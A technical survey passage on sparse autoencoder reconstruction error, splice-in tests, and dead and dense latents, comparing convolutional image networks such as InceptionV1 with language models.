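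On ResNet-34, the methods' ranking by MSE is the exact reverse of their ranking by KL divergence. FACE should do well on KL divergence, since its loss includes it. Comparing ICE with CRAFT is more informative, because neither uses the classifier during training. Bhusal and colleagues tested both on two networks and three datasets. ICE had the lower MSE in all six cases but the lower KL divergence in only three, so MSE predicted which method would have the lower KL divergence no better than chance. CRAFT's use of crops may explain part of the gap in MSE.

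Even the best ImageNet values allow sizeable changes in the output. Pinsker's inequality bounds the difference between two distributions by the square root of their divergence, so an average KL of 0.22 could mean that up to a third of the probability moves from some classes to others. However, a KL term with a weight of only about 10⁻⁵ was enough to improve how well FACE's concepts accounted for the network's decisions on ImageNet and COCO. If the same holds for SAEs, a researcher might protect the directions that matter to the classifier without losing much accuracy elsewhere.

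### Classifiers trained on the sparse code

For SAEs, the closest available evidence comes from the final output of image encoders. Olson and colleagues trained one linear classifier on the original vectors and another on the SAE's coefficients z, then compared the two classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet and on harder variants of it. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs selected for being difficult, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions. The SAEs had eight times as many latents as the original vectors had dimensions.

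| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 80.14% → 78.28% | 5.00% → 2.61% | 27.34% → 23.21% |
| DINOv2 | 83.23% → 83.84% | 58.19% → 61.83% | 75.15% → 66.31% |
| CLIP | 79.67% → 81.85% | 42.07% → 39.56% | 57.54% → 55.77% |

This experiment probes the code by training a new classifier on the latents, whereas a splice-in test would pass the reconstruction through the network's own classifier. With eight times as many inputs, the new classifier can use combinations that were unavailable before. That is how DINOv2 and CLIP could score higher on ImageNet, even though an SAE cannot add information about the image that its input did not contain.

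The probe is also more lenient than a splice-in test. The reconstruction is a linear function of the code, so a linear classifier on the code can reproduce any linear classifier on the reconstruction, including the network's original one. The probe can therefore show a gain even when a splice-in test would show a serious loss. A drop on the probe, as for the ResNet, is a worse sign, because even a classifier fitted to the code could not make up for what was missing.

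The ResNet's drop may have other causes, however. Olson and colleagues trained all the classifiers with the same settings, so the classifier on the code may have learned less well. They attribute the drop to the ResNet's ImageNet-specific features. When they removed the sparsity penalty, the results were similar to those from the original vectors, which suggests that the penalty, not the larger number of inputs, caused the differences.

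Accuracy on ImageNet-A falls by almost half, but that is about 180 of 7,500 images, and the ResNet was already wrong on 95% of the dataset. The losses on ImageNet and ImageNet-R are better evidence that the code lacks something. All these figures are for one vector per image, not a spatial feature map.

### How much error a transformer tolerates

A dictionary can omit the finest detail of a network's activations without harm if the network can do without it. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) measured this tolerance in DINOv3, a vision transformer, to decide how accurate their block-sparse featurizers (dictionaries made of groups of directions) had to be. They rounded the activations more and more coarsely and passed them to linear classifiers they had already trained and kept fixed. Performance on image classification and segmentation barely dropped until R² fell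 to about 0.8. Depth estimation needed an R² of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy.

The same error can be harmless for one task and harmful for another. This matters for convolutional networks too, because researchers normally score a splice-in test on the task they have labels for. A dictionary that preserves an image's class may still lose information about distance or exact outlines. A classifier discards that information in pooling, but another network built on the same feature map might use it.

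The thresholds probably do not apply to SAEs, even on DINOv3. Rounding changes every entry of the vector slightly. If the resulting error is spread evenly over 768 directions, each direction receives about 0.13% of it, and the output of a filter that reads one direction barely changes. An SAE with the same R² might instead leave out a few directions entirely, and an R² of 0.8 would then be too low for any filter that depends on them. This is why comparisons with random perturbations of the same length are useful.

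### The missing test on middle layers

There seems to be no published splice-in result for an SAE on a middle layer of a convolutional network, though one could easily be overlooked in an appendix. Results on last layers are a poor substitute, because an error at mixed3b in InceptionV1 still has to pass through seven inception blocks, each with its own filters and ReLUs. Neither the formula for the class scores nor the calculation for a single 5×5 filter applies to that whole path.

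Experiments that edit latents do not show how much of the computation the error carries either, because they can leave the error in place. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) strengthens or weakens one latent at a time in DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, another vision transformer. It adds only the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions to the original activation, because passing on the edited reconstruction would mix its errors with the effect of the edit. In the three-channel example, removing the latent for the second axis this way gives (4, 0, 1), whereas the edited reconstruction would be (4, 0, 0). This is sensible for finding out what a latent does, but the network can still use everything in the error, so a successful edit does not show how much the dictionary has missed.

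A splice-in test on mixed3b would be severe for the existing dictionaries because it replaces every position at once, including the weak background that Gorton's training sample mostly left out. A researcher could splice in the strong and weak positions separately to see where the damage comes from. The result would also depend on which channels are replaced. Gorton's first dictionary covers only the 5×5 branch, so testing it would leave the other 384 channels intact, along with any copies they contain of the lost information.

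### Networks that are sparse from the start

Another solution is to build the sparsity into the network, so there is no reconstruction and no error. In *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks*, Wu (2025) inserted a TopK step between the average pooling and the final linear layer of a ResNet-18. For each image, this step keeps the 4 largest of 512 values and sets the others to zero. Wu then trained the whole network on photographs of galaxies, starting from ImageNet weights, so that the convolutional layers could adapt to the TopK step.

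The sparse networks lost little accuracy. One task was to predict a galaxy's metallicity, the abundance of oxygen relative to hydrogen, in dex, a logarithmic unit. The values in the sample have a scatter of 0.207 dex. The sparse network's typical error was 0.087 dex with its two most common features and 0.086 with four, compared with 0.085 for an ordinary convolutional network. On a second task, recognising galaxies with an active nucleus, a linear classifier on four features of a sparse network reached an accuracy of 0.85, compared with 0.89 for a highly tuned convolutional network from earlier work.

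Wu also reduced the features of an ordinary convolutional network to their principal components and fitted a linear regression to them. Eight components accounted for more than 95% of the variance, but the metallicity error was 0.092 dex, against 0.085 for a sparse network with eight active features. With two components it was 0.175. So a small part of the variance contained information that this task needed. The two methods were nearly equal at predicting the brightness of spectral lines, with errors of 0.2396 for eight components and 0.2389 for eight active features. The metallicity error rose to 0.203 when Wu added a third component, which is odd for a linear regression on so many galaxies, so the figures for the smallest numbers of components deserve some caution.

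The larger drawback is that the sparse network is a different network, so it cannot explain one that is already in use. It can replace an ordinary network if a researcher is free to train from scratch or fine-tune, as Wu was. Its sparsity also applies to only one layer. The convolutional layers below still produce dense feature maps, and explaining how they produce the four features raises the original problem again. Four active features per image would probably be too few for ImageNet, since separating a thousand kinds of object may need more features than predicting a few properties of galaxies.

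## What the error contains in language models, and whether convolutional networks match

The best way to reduce the reconstruction error depends on what the error contains. A wider dictionary will help if the error consists mainly of features that the dictionary has not learned. It will help much less if the error consists of activity that no sparse sum can express, or of mistakes by the SAE. Almost all the research on this question uses language models.

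### Rival explanations of the error

Chris Olah argued in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that dictionaries leave many of a model's features unlearned. Anthropic had trained a dictionary with 13 million latents on its language model Claude, and some latents represented individual San Francisco neighbourhoods. Claude can also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there, and each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such places. Olah took this as a sign that Claude has at least 100 times as many features as the dictionary, most of them very rare. He compared the unlearned features to dark matter because they may influence the model yet be too rare for any practical dictionary to learn. He inferred their number from what Claude knows rather than measuring it, and the inference depends on Claude giving each coffee shop its own direction.

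Rare features missing from a dictionary can add up to a large error, even though each one contributes almost nothing. If a dictionary lacks 100 million features and each occurs in one activation vector in 10 million, a vector contains ten of them on average.

Some activity may instead have the wrong shape for a sparse dictionary. Gao and colleagues found that the error of language-model dictionaries falls as a power law in width, but approaches a constant above zero. They suggested that activations contain an unstructured part similar to random noise. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a test of this idea in which the exponent of the power law was about −0.26 for activations from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and −0.04 for Gaussian noise with the same number of dimensions. Under a pure power law, doubling the width would cut the error by 16% for the activations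 and by less than 3% for the noise. Curved features also fit badly, because straight directions can only approximate a curve piece by piece.

The SAE can also introduce errors of its own. Its encoder chooses the active latents in a single step and may pick the wrong ones or give them the wrong coefficients. Anders and Bloom (2024), in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, list poor training as one possible cause and suggest that SAEs may need more active latents per vector.

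Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, combine these explanations in one sum:

e = missing features + dense part + introduced error

The dense part is whatever does not fit into a small number of dimensions, such as noise. A researcher observes only the total error e, so the terms are hard to tell apart.

### Predicting the error from the activation

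Engels and colleagues split the error with a linear regression. They took published dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, two families of language models, and collected about 247,000 activation vectors. On 150,000 of these they fitted a matrix B and a constant vector g so that

e ≈ Bx + g

and they tested the fit on the rest. They call the predicted part the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error.

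The three-channel example shows why this might distinguish between the explanations. If the dictionary has no latent for the third channel but reconstructs the other two perfectly, the error is always (0, 0, x₃), which a linear map can reproduce exactly. If the dictionary has a latent for every channel but TopK keeps only two, the channel with the smallest value is lost, and no linear map can reproduce the error for every input. For example, the error is (0, 0, 1) for the input (4, 2, 1) but (1, 0, 0) for (1, 2, 4).

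On the language models, the regression's R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 across dictionaries, and was lower for wider dictionaries and those with more active latents. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95. Wider and narrower dictionaries had high error on mostly the same tokens (words or pieces of words).

Engels and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.5 between the activation and the error predicted by the regression. The similarity would be near 1 if the regression only corrected for shrinkage in the Gemma reconstructions, which were about 10% shorter than the activations.

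They summarise their result by saying that the regression can predict about half of the error vector. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that their R² is an average over the entries of the vector, which may differ from the share of the total variance that the regression explains. For example, suppose the error has a variance of 9 in one channel and 1 in another, and the regression explains 90% of the first and 10% of the second. The average is 50%, but the regression explains 8.2 of the total variance of 10, or 82%.

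Width affects the two parts differently. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted this curve to dictionaries with an L0 of about 60:

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × width^(−0.317)

It gives an FVU of 31% at 16,384 latents and 22% at about a million. At the smaller width, the linear and nonlinear errors were about equal, which puts the nonlinear error at roughly 16% of the variance. Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear error hardly changes with width, so the linear error would fall from about 15% of the variance to 6%. In some other layers, the nonlinear error also fell somewhat. This pattern would be expected if wider dictionaries mainly learn features that narrower ones miss, although the constant of 18.6% is an extrapolation beyond the measured widths.

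Dictionaries trained on a narrower subject give similar evidence. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs on clinical text with the same Gemma model and compared them with general-purpose SAEs. The clinical SAEs had a smaller error, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. Apparently their latents captured clinical features that a general dictionary leaves in the linear error.

### What the two parts are made of

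Engels and colleagues propose that the linear error consists mostly of missing features and the dense part, while the nonlinear error is mostly introduced by the SAE. To test their method on data with a known answer, they treated an SAE's reconstructions as activations, hid some of its latents to imitate missing features, and added noise. The estimated dense part correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and the estimated introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the SAE's output. But when they built the artificial activations from random directions, the method failed even without noise. It therefore depends on some property of learned directions that nobody has identified.

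They also trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one Gemma dictionary. The SAE for the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear error left 59%. A language model used short descriptions of the latents to predict when they would fire, and it did about five percentage points better on the linear error. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. If the linear error were mainly a sparse sum of missing features, a new SAE should explain much more than 46% of its variance.

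Losing the nonlinear error hurts the model's performance. Engels and colleagues added one part of the error at a time back to the reconstruction, substituted the result into the model, and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear error may have helped slightly more.

Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary's directions fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search procedure, to choose the coefficients at the same L0. The total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but its nonlinear part stayed almost constant. So if the SAE does introduce the nonlinear error, inaccurate directions are a more likely source than the encoder's choice of latents. The encoder could still contribute, because gradient pursuit is a greedy search and may miss the best combination of latents.

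How the activations are prepared can matter more than the number of latents or the L0. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes dictionaries for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left unexplained 33% of the variance outside one dominant direction. Removing this direction before training and adding it back afterwards reduced the error outside it by about a third in Qwen, but by only 0.8 to 4.9% in the other models tested. Some of the error in Qwen was therefore avoidable without more latents or a higher L0, and a wider dictionary would have been an inefficient way to fix it.

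### Random changes of the same length

If a splice-in test damages a model, the cause could be the size of the error or its direction. Wes Gurnee separated the two in 2024 by comparing SAE errors in GPT-2 small with random changes of the same length. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) recount in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that the SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more than the random changes did. This suggested that SAEs are especially prone to losing information the model uses.

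The comparison was not quite fair, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If activations have 100 dimensions but vary in only ten, a completely random change puts, on average, 10% of its squared length into those ten. An SAE trained on these activations will make nearly all its errors in those ten dimensions, which later layers presumably also use.

Lee and Heimersheim therefore replaced the random directions with more realistic ones. They took the difference between two artificial vectors with the same average and covariance as real activations, or between two real activations from elsewhere in the text. Both kinds of change generally affected the predictions about as much as the SAE error did. In layer 6 the match was close at every L0 they tried, but the results varied considerably between layers. Engels and colleagues' statement that the excess damage disappears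 with the better baseline is therefore slightly too strong.

An SAE error is about as harmful as an ordinary change of the same size, which can still be very harmful. When Gao and colleagues replaced the activations of one GPT-4 layer with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

### Error nodes in circuit graphs

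Researchers also encounter the error when they trace how a model computes an answer by drawing a graph with latents as nodes and the influences between them as links. The latents alone would not reproduce the model's activations, so each layer also gets an error node for everything its dictionary failed to reconstruct. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Marks and colleagues (2024) found that removing some of these error nodes severely disrupted a circuit. The graph then depends on nodes that nobody can interpret.

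The survey also gives figures from Ameisen and colleagues (2025), who applied transcoders, dictionaries trained to predict a layer's output from its input, to an 18-layer language model. They traced the paths from input to output and weighted each by its strength. With a separate transcoder for each layer, paths that avoided every error node carried 37% of the total influence. With a cross-layer transcoder of the same total size, whose latents can contribute to several layers at once, the share was 61%.

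Most of this improvement seems to come from shorter paths. The share of influence that avoids error nodes in a single step rose only from 0.78 to 0.80, while the average path shrank from 3.7 steps to 2.3. If the single-step share were the same at every step, the share avoiding error nodes over a whole path would be 0.78^3.7, or 40%, for the separate transcoders and 0.80^2.3, or 60%, for the cross-layer one. These rough estimates are close to the measured scores.

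### How InceptionV1 differs from a language model

InceptionV1 also differs most from a transformer in path length. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total that all later layers receive, so an early latent can influence a late layer directly. In InceptionV1, each block passes its output only to the next, so anything mixed3b contributes must go through all seven later blocks. If dictionaries on those blocks kept 80% of the influence at each step, only 0.8⁷, or 21%, would reach the output without passing through an error node.

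The lack of a residual stream may also make each layer easier to describe. A transformer's residual stream contains information from earlier layers that the current layer doesn't use, and a dictionary has to reconstruct all of it. In mixed3b, a dictionary has to reconstruct only what that block computed.

The ReLU ensures that no activation in InceptionV1 is negative, so setting any negative entry of the reconstruction to zero always brings it closer to the true value. This correction is not available for a transformer's running total. The ReLU also complicates the regression, because channel averages above zero can give the error a large constant part. Unless the researcher subtracts the average error first, the constant g alone could look like a successful prediction.

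Spatial overlap reduces the amount of independent data. Neighbouring positions in mixed3b receive input from mostly the same pixels, whereas neighbouring tokens in a text are usually different words. About 255 complete feature maps supply 200,000 activation vectors, but those vectors would cover far fewer scenes than the same number taken from thousands of images.

A language model makes a prediction after every token, so a thousand tokens give a thousand measurements of the loss, whereas InceptionV1 makes only one prediction from all 784 vectors of mixed3b. InceptionV1's cross-entropy loss on the correct class is a reasonable counterpart to next-token loss, but measuring it with the same precision takes many more activation vectors.

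Finally, the convolutional dictionaries have far fewer latents than the language model ones. The narrowest dictionary that Engels and colleagues analysed for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B had 16,384 latents, twice as many as Bozoukov's for mixed4a and over 20 times as many as Gorton's first one for mixed3b. Relative to the size of its layer, however, the Gemma dictionary is smaller than either convolutional one, with an expansion factor of only about 5.

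The net effect of these differences on the linear share is unclear. Photographs of a thousand kinds of object are a narrower subject than general text, and results from the clinical dictionaries suggest that a narrower subject leaves less linear error. But Gorton's and Bozoukov's training samples favoured positions with strong activations, so their dictionaries may lack features for weakly activated backgrounds, which would increase the linear share.

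### The closest evidence from image networks

No one seems to have published a repeat of the regression, the equal-length control or the circuit graphs with SAE error nodes on a convolutional network, though a thorough search might find one. In a post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic recall first trying dictionary learning on very simple networks for recognising handwritten digits. They had expected these to be easier than language models, but describe them as an example of a real network that they still don't understand.

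*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* mentions one result on ResNet-18. Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that SAEs had a lower error at the same L0 when the network was more robust to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause a mistake. The error thus varies with how the network was trained. Gorton and Lewis think robust networks store fewer features in superposition, which would leave fewer for the dictionary to miss. Other explanations are possible. For instance, robust networks may ignore fine textures and so have simpler activations.

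In an extra experiment, Olson and colleagues left out the activation function of their vision SAEs, so that a linear classifier received all the encoder's values instead of the few that the function normally keeps. This improved ImageNet accuracy for the sparsest SAEs, which suggests that the encoder's weights kept information about the classes that the sparsity step then removed. That result is not very surprising, because without the sparsity step the encoder is a linear map with more outputs than inputs, and such a map usually loses no information.

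*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* trained dictionaries of the same width on transformer activations for photographs and for text. With 32 active latents, the error was 0.32 to 0.40 for the image encoders and 0.19 to 0.30 for the text models. In SigLIP 2, which has both an image encoder and a text encoder, the error was 0.34 for images and 0.21 for text.

| SigLIP 2 (base) | 32 active latents | 64 | 128 |
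|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Text encoder | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The image encoder needs more than four times as many active latents to match the text encoder. A plausible reason is that a photograph contains more than a caption. If so, the L0 is too low for the images, and the dictionary isn't necessarily missing features. Published L0 values for language models may therefore be a poor guide for feature maps. However, a single position in mixed3b depends on only a small part of the image, so it may need fewer latents than a whole photograph.

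### Repeating the regression on mixed3b

The regression would take little compute to repeat on mixed3b. It needs a dictionary for all 480 channels, not only the 96 of the 5×5 branch. Sampling 20 random positions from each of 10,000 images not used to train the dictionary would give 200,000 vectors. The prediction for each channel has 481 coefficients, so 150,000 vectors are plenty for the fit. The remaining 50,000, used for testing, should come from different images, because overlapping positions would make the test too easy.

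After setting negative entries of the reconstruction to zero, the researcher would calculate e for every vector, fit B and g, and report

linear share = 1 − Σ‖e − Bx − g‖² / Σ‖e − ē‖²

where ē is the average error and the sums run over the test vectors. This formula pools the channels, so it gives the share of the total error instead of an average over entries. Reporting it separately for strong and weak positions would show whether the background contains most of the missing features. For the effect of width, the researcher would train dictionaries with expansion factors from 4 to 64 at the same L0. A shrinking linear error beside a constant nonlinear one would match Gemma.

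The method also needs testing on data with a known answer, since it failed on random directions and might fail on non-negative activations. As in the Gemma experiment, the researcher could hide some latents in the dictionary's own reconstructions and check whether the regression recovers them.

The researcher would splice in the reconstruction alone, then with the linear error added, then with the nonlinear error added, and compare the classification loss. For the equal-length control, each image could receive another image's error vectors, rescaled at each position to the right length. These vectors have realistic directions and similar correlations between neighbouring positions, but are unrelated to the image that receives them. If an image's own errors raise the loss more than the borrowed ones, the dictionary is losing content that the classifier needs for that image.

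Even a clear result would leave some ambiguity for curves, which mixed3b represents in detail. Suppose orientation forms a circle in activation space, and the dictionary covers it with eight evenly spaced latents, only one of which fires at a time. The reconstruction leaves 5% of the variance unexplained, and a linear regression predicts only 5% of this error. Nearly all of the error would count as nonlinear, even though the encoder always chose the best latent and every latent's direction lies exactly on the circle. A researcher could detect this case by letting a second latent fire. Two neighbouring directions can exactly reproduce any orientation between them, so the error would vanish. If the error were noise, a second latent would barely reduce it.

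## Latents that never fire and latents that fire almost everywhere

A dictionary's width counts every latent, including those that never fire. These add nothing to any reconstruction, so a wide dictionary can have the capacity of a much narrower one. Other latents fire on a large share of activation vectors, which seems to contradict the idea of a sparse description. Language-model dictionaries often contain both kinds. Papers on convolutional networks rarely report how many there are of either, and both kinds need careful definition on a feature map.

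### What counts as dead or dense

A latent is dead if it never fires on a stated sample of activation vectors, so the label depends on the sample size. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) uses 100,000 held-out examples. A latent that fires on average once in a million vectors has a 90% chance of being counted as dead on a sample of 100,000 vectors, but only a 0.005% chance on 10 million.

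Identifying dense latents requires a threshold as well as a sample. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) sets it at 10% of tokens. Latents in narrow dictionaries exceed a fixed threshold more easily, because the average latent fires on a share of vectors equal to L0 divided by the dictionary's width. Gorton's dictionary for conv2d0, a layer with 64 channels, has 128 latents, so with an L0 of 13 the average latent would count as dense. In Bozoukov's much wider dictionary for mixed4a, the average latent fires on only 0.4% of vectors.

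In an image network, a latent's measured firing rate also depends on whether a researcher counts positions or images. Suppose a latent fires at 0.5% of positions, which is about four of the 784 in mixed3b. If the firings were independent, the latent would fire at least once in 1 − 0.995⁷⁸⁴, or 98%, of images. Real firings cluster, however. If they came in patches of 20 positions, an average image would contain 0.2 patches, and the latent would fire in only about 18% of images.

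The choice of positions also affects which latents appear never to fire. Gorton and Bozoukov sampled ten positions per image, favouring those with strong activation vectors. Ten positions make up 1.3% of the grid in mixed3b and 5% of the 14 by 14 grid in mixed4a, so a latent that doesn't fire at any of them may still fire elsewhere on the map. With TopK, for instance, object latents might keep another latent out of the top k at every strong position, but that latent could still fire on a patch of sky, where the object latents are near zero.

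A latent's density can change just as much with the choice of positions. If an object fills the 10 strongest of 100 positions and a latent fires on five of them and nowhere else, the latent's density is 50% over those 10 positions and 5% over the whole map.

### How a latent dies

A latent that doesn't fire receives no gradient. For one activation vector x with the error e, the slopes of the squared error for latent i are

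decoder direction: −2 zᵢ e

encoder weights: −2 (dᵢ · e)(x − b) if the latent is active, otherwise 0

where zᵢ is its coefficient and dᵢ its direction. If zᵢ is zero, both slopes are zero. An L1 penalty doesn't help, because it only pushes active coefficients down. A latent that is silent on every training vector therefore keeps its weights, and it can return only if something else changes, such as the shared offset b or the other latents.

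TopK can also cause a latent to die. Take the activation (4, 2, 1) again, with one latent along each axis and k = 2. The latent for the third channel has a value of 1 before the selection, but TopK keeps only the 4 and the 2 and sets the 1 to zero. If the third channel is the weakest of the three on every training vector, its latent never fires, even if the channel is always active.

Latents that are active at the start can also die during training. Simon and colleagues trained L1 dictionaries on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, and the dictionaries began with no dead latents. At the strongest of four penalties, about 80% of the latents died. They also describe a problem with Adam, a common training algorithm that keeps running averages of past gradients. When a latent fires after a long time without firing, outdated averages can cause such a large step that the latent stops firing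 again.

### Activation outliers

Simon and colleagues investigated why the same SAE settings left almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. Most of the dead latents were dead before training began. The cause was a large average activation, usually from a few dimensions with high and nearly constant values.

Suppose one activation dimension is always about 1,000 and the others vary by about 1. That dimension contributes about +10 to a new latent with a weight of +0.01 on it, so the latent fires on every input, while a latent with a weight of −0.01 gets about −10 and never fires.

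They measure the severity of this with γ, the length of the average activation divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For an SAE with random initial weights, the share of latents that can never get past the ReLU is approximately

Φ(−C / γ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and C is the largest fluctuation, in standard deviations, expected in the sample, which is 4.26 for 100,000 vectors. The formula predicts that 20% of latents are dead at γ = 5 and 42% at γ = 20. The share approaches 50% as γ grows, because half of all random directions point away from the average. Under TopK, a latent must also have one of the k largest activations to fire. With k = 64 and 8,192 latents, the corresponding formula predicts that 94% are dead at γ = 5. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the measured rate of deaths by ReLU and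 0.89 with the rate of deaths by TopK.

Training revives some of these latents. In experiments on synthetic data with γ = 20, the latents that were dead because TopK selected others revived within about 200,000 steps, as the values of the selected latents shrank. The latents whose values had stayed below zero revived only as b slowly approached the average activation, and they stayed dead when Simon and colleagues froze b. At γ of 30 or more, 75 to 90% of all latents were still dead after two million steps.

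Starting b at the average activation avoids the problem. On ESM3, a protein model, this cut the initial death rate from 83% to almost zero. The centred SAE also captured more known biological concepts, 100 of 187 with 2,048 latents, compared with 73 for an uncentred SAE with 8,192.

However, a few very long vectors can distort the average. In one layer of the vision transformer DINOv3-B, the initial death rate was 58% without centring, 92% when centring with the average, and zero with the geometric median, which a minority of extreme vectors barely affects. Feature maps could have a similar problem if a researcher computed b only from strong positions, because b would then lie far from the typical background vector.

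None of the 19 models in the study is a convolutional image network, so we can only estimate how its results apply to InceptionV1. Active channels in InceptionV1 all have positive means. If a channel is on at half of the positions, always with the same value, its mean equals its standard deviation, and γ would be 1 if every channel were like this. Channels that are on less often, or that vary more when they are on, would lower γ. For γ to reach 5, channels with a constant value when on would have to be on at 96% of positions. ReLUs alone therefore shouldn't kill many latents this way.

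There are two reasons to be cautious about the measured γ. Strong positions have more active channels, so sampling them probably raises γ. Simon and colleagues also rescale each vector to a common length before measuring γ, and this rescaling raised γ by a median factor of 5.3 in a larger DINOv3 model.

### Reviving dead latents

Resampling gives a dead latent new weights. For each dead latent, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* draws a random activation vector and computes that vector's reconstruction error. It scales the error to length 1 and uses the result as the latent's new direction. It sets the latent's encoder weights to a tenth of that direction and its encoder offset to zero.

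A resampled latent can still fail to fire under TopK. Suppose k = 2 and the dictionary has latents for only the first two channels. The error on (4, 2, 1) is then (0, 0, 1), and a resampled latent gets the encoder weights (0, 0, 0.1). Its activation on the same vector is only 0.1, so TopK discards it and keeps 4 and 2. On (3, 0, 1) the second channel is zero, so the new latent is in the top two and starts to learn.

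Random draws from a full feature map would also land mostly on the background. If 90 of 100 positions are background, about nine in ten resampled latents would start from errors at background positions.

A less abrupt approach is to add an auxiliary loss that measures how well the strongest dead latents could reconstruct the error left by the live ones, so that some gradient reaches latents the main loss cannot move. Gao and colleagues combined this loss with an encoder initialized as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially responds to the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Up to 90% of latents died in their tests without such measures, while 7% were dead in the dictionary of 16 million latents they trained with both.

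The auxiliary loss also uses a ReLU, so it gives no gradient to latents stuck below zero. Simon and colleagues found that it mainly keeps latents from dying when the TopK threshold falls. In one ESM3 layer, it reduced the share of dead latents after training from about 75% to 25%, while centring kept that share near zero. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) found that, with the auxiliary loss, sparser SAEs took much longer to recover their dead latents, especially when they had many latents.

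Tied weights keep the encoder equal to the transpose of the decoder throughout training, not only at the start as in Gao and colleagues' initialisation. This may prevent some latents from dying, because a latent's encoder cannot drift away from its decoder direction. It cannot revive a dead latent, because the gradient for the shared weights is the sum of the two slopes above, and both are zero.

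### Dead latents in convolutional dictionaries

Bozoukov used tied weights to avoid dead latents in mixed4a to mixed4e, with k = 32 and an expansion factor of 16. The paper cites Gao and colleagues to support tying the weights, but their result is for weights that are tied only at initialization. The loss is the MSE alone, so training probably did not include the auxiliary loss. The paper doesn't report how many latents stayed dead.

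Gorton doesn't give a count either, but notes in a footnote that one of the training choices "seemed to help avoid dead neurons". The choices described on that page include leaving the length of the decoder directions free, oversampling strong positions and training on a single branch. Oversampling is a plausible candidate, because the L1 penalty keeps latents from firing on faint vectors, so a training set full of background gives most latents little to learn from. The free decoder length could also matter, because it changes how the penalty acts on each latent. The remark is an impression from training and doesn't establish a cause.

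Counts of dead latents are also hard to find for ResNet or ConvNeXt dictionaries, though an appendix may contain one. Such a count hardly applies to Flovik's ResNet-18 dictionary because its encoder is linear.

A few figures for dead latents are available for language models, and the best known comes from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*. According to Gao and colleagues, only 12 million of the 34 million latents in its largest dictionary were alive, so about 65% were dead. If the same share of Bozoukov's 8,192 latents for mixed4a were dead, about 2,900 would remain, and the effective expansion factor would be 5.6 instead of 16.

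There is little reason to expect the same share of dead latents in convolutional dictionaries. Gao and colleagues found that the share grows with width, and the convolutional dictionaries are thousands of times narrower. Bozoukov also trained each dictionary on about a billion vectors, so an average latent would fire almost four million times during training. But Simon and colleagues found that the vision models they tested tended to have more dead latents than the language models.

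Researchers who don't count dead latents can also draw wrong conclusions about methods. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested several SAE designs on artificial activations with known features. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, recovered the features best overall but did worse at low L0. Dead latents seemed to explain the drop better than any flaw in the design. A researcher comparing dictionaries on InceptionV1 without counting dead latents could easily blame the design.

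### Dense latents as artefacts or as features

Some researchers treat dense latents as a training fault and add a penalty to remove them. The outlier study partly supports this view, because a large average activation makes some latents fire on every input from the start. In early experiments with L1 dictionaries, *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* likewise found that a small set of latents fired on every example while most of the dictionary went unused.

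Sun and colleagues argue that many dense latents represent something real. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of the language model Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect. These results held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training also did not reduce the number of dense latents.

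This test shows that the activations cause the dense latents, but not that the model uses these latents' directions. If the dense latents only reconstructed a large constant offset, removing their directions would also remove the offset, and the new SAE would still learn few dense latents.

Sun and colleagues found that dense latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, which suggests that they don't just encode a constant offset. They scored each latent by multiplying the cosine similarity between its encoder vector and its best partner's by the same measure for the decoder vectors. Two similarities of −0.95 give a score of 0.90, and most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. An SAE's coefficients cannot be negative, so it needs two latents to represent a quantity that goes both above and below its usual value, but only one to represent a constant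 offset.

Other tests found that some dense latents track a token's distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. A fifth of the dense latents in layer 25 (21 of them) raise or lower the probability that the next word begins with a particular letter. Removing certain others changed the model's uncertainty about the next word much more than removing randomly chosen latents. This is stronger evidence than density alone because it links the latents to the output.

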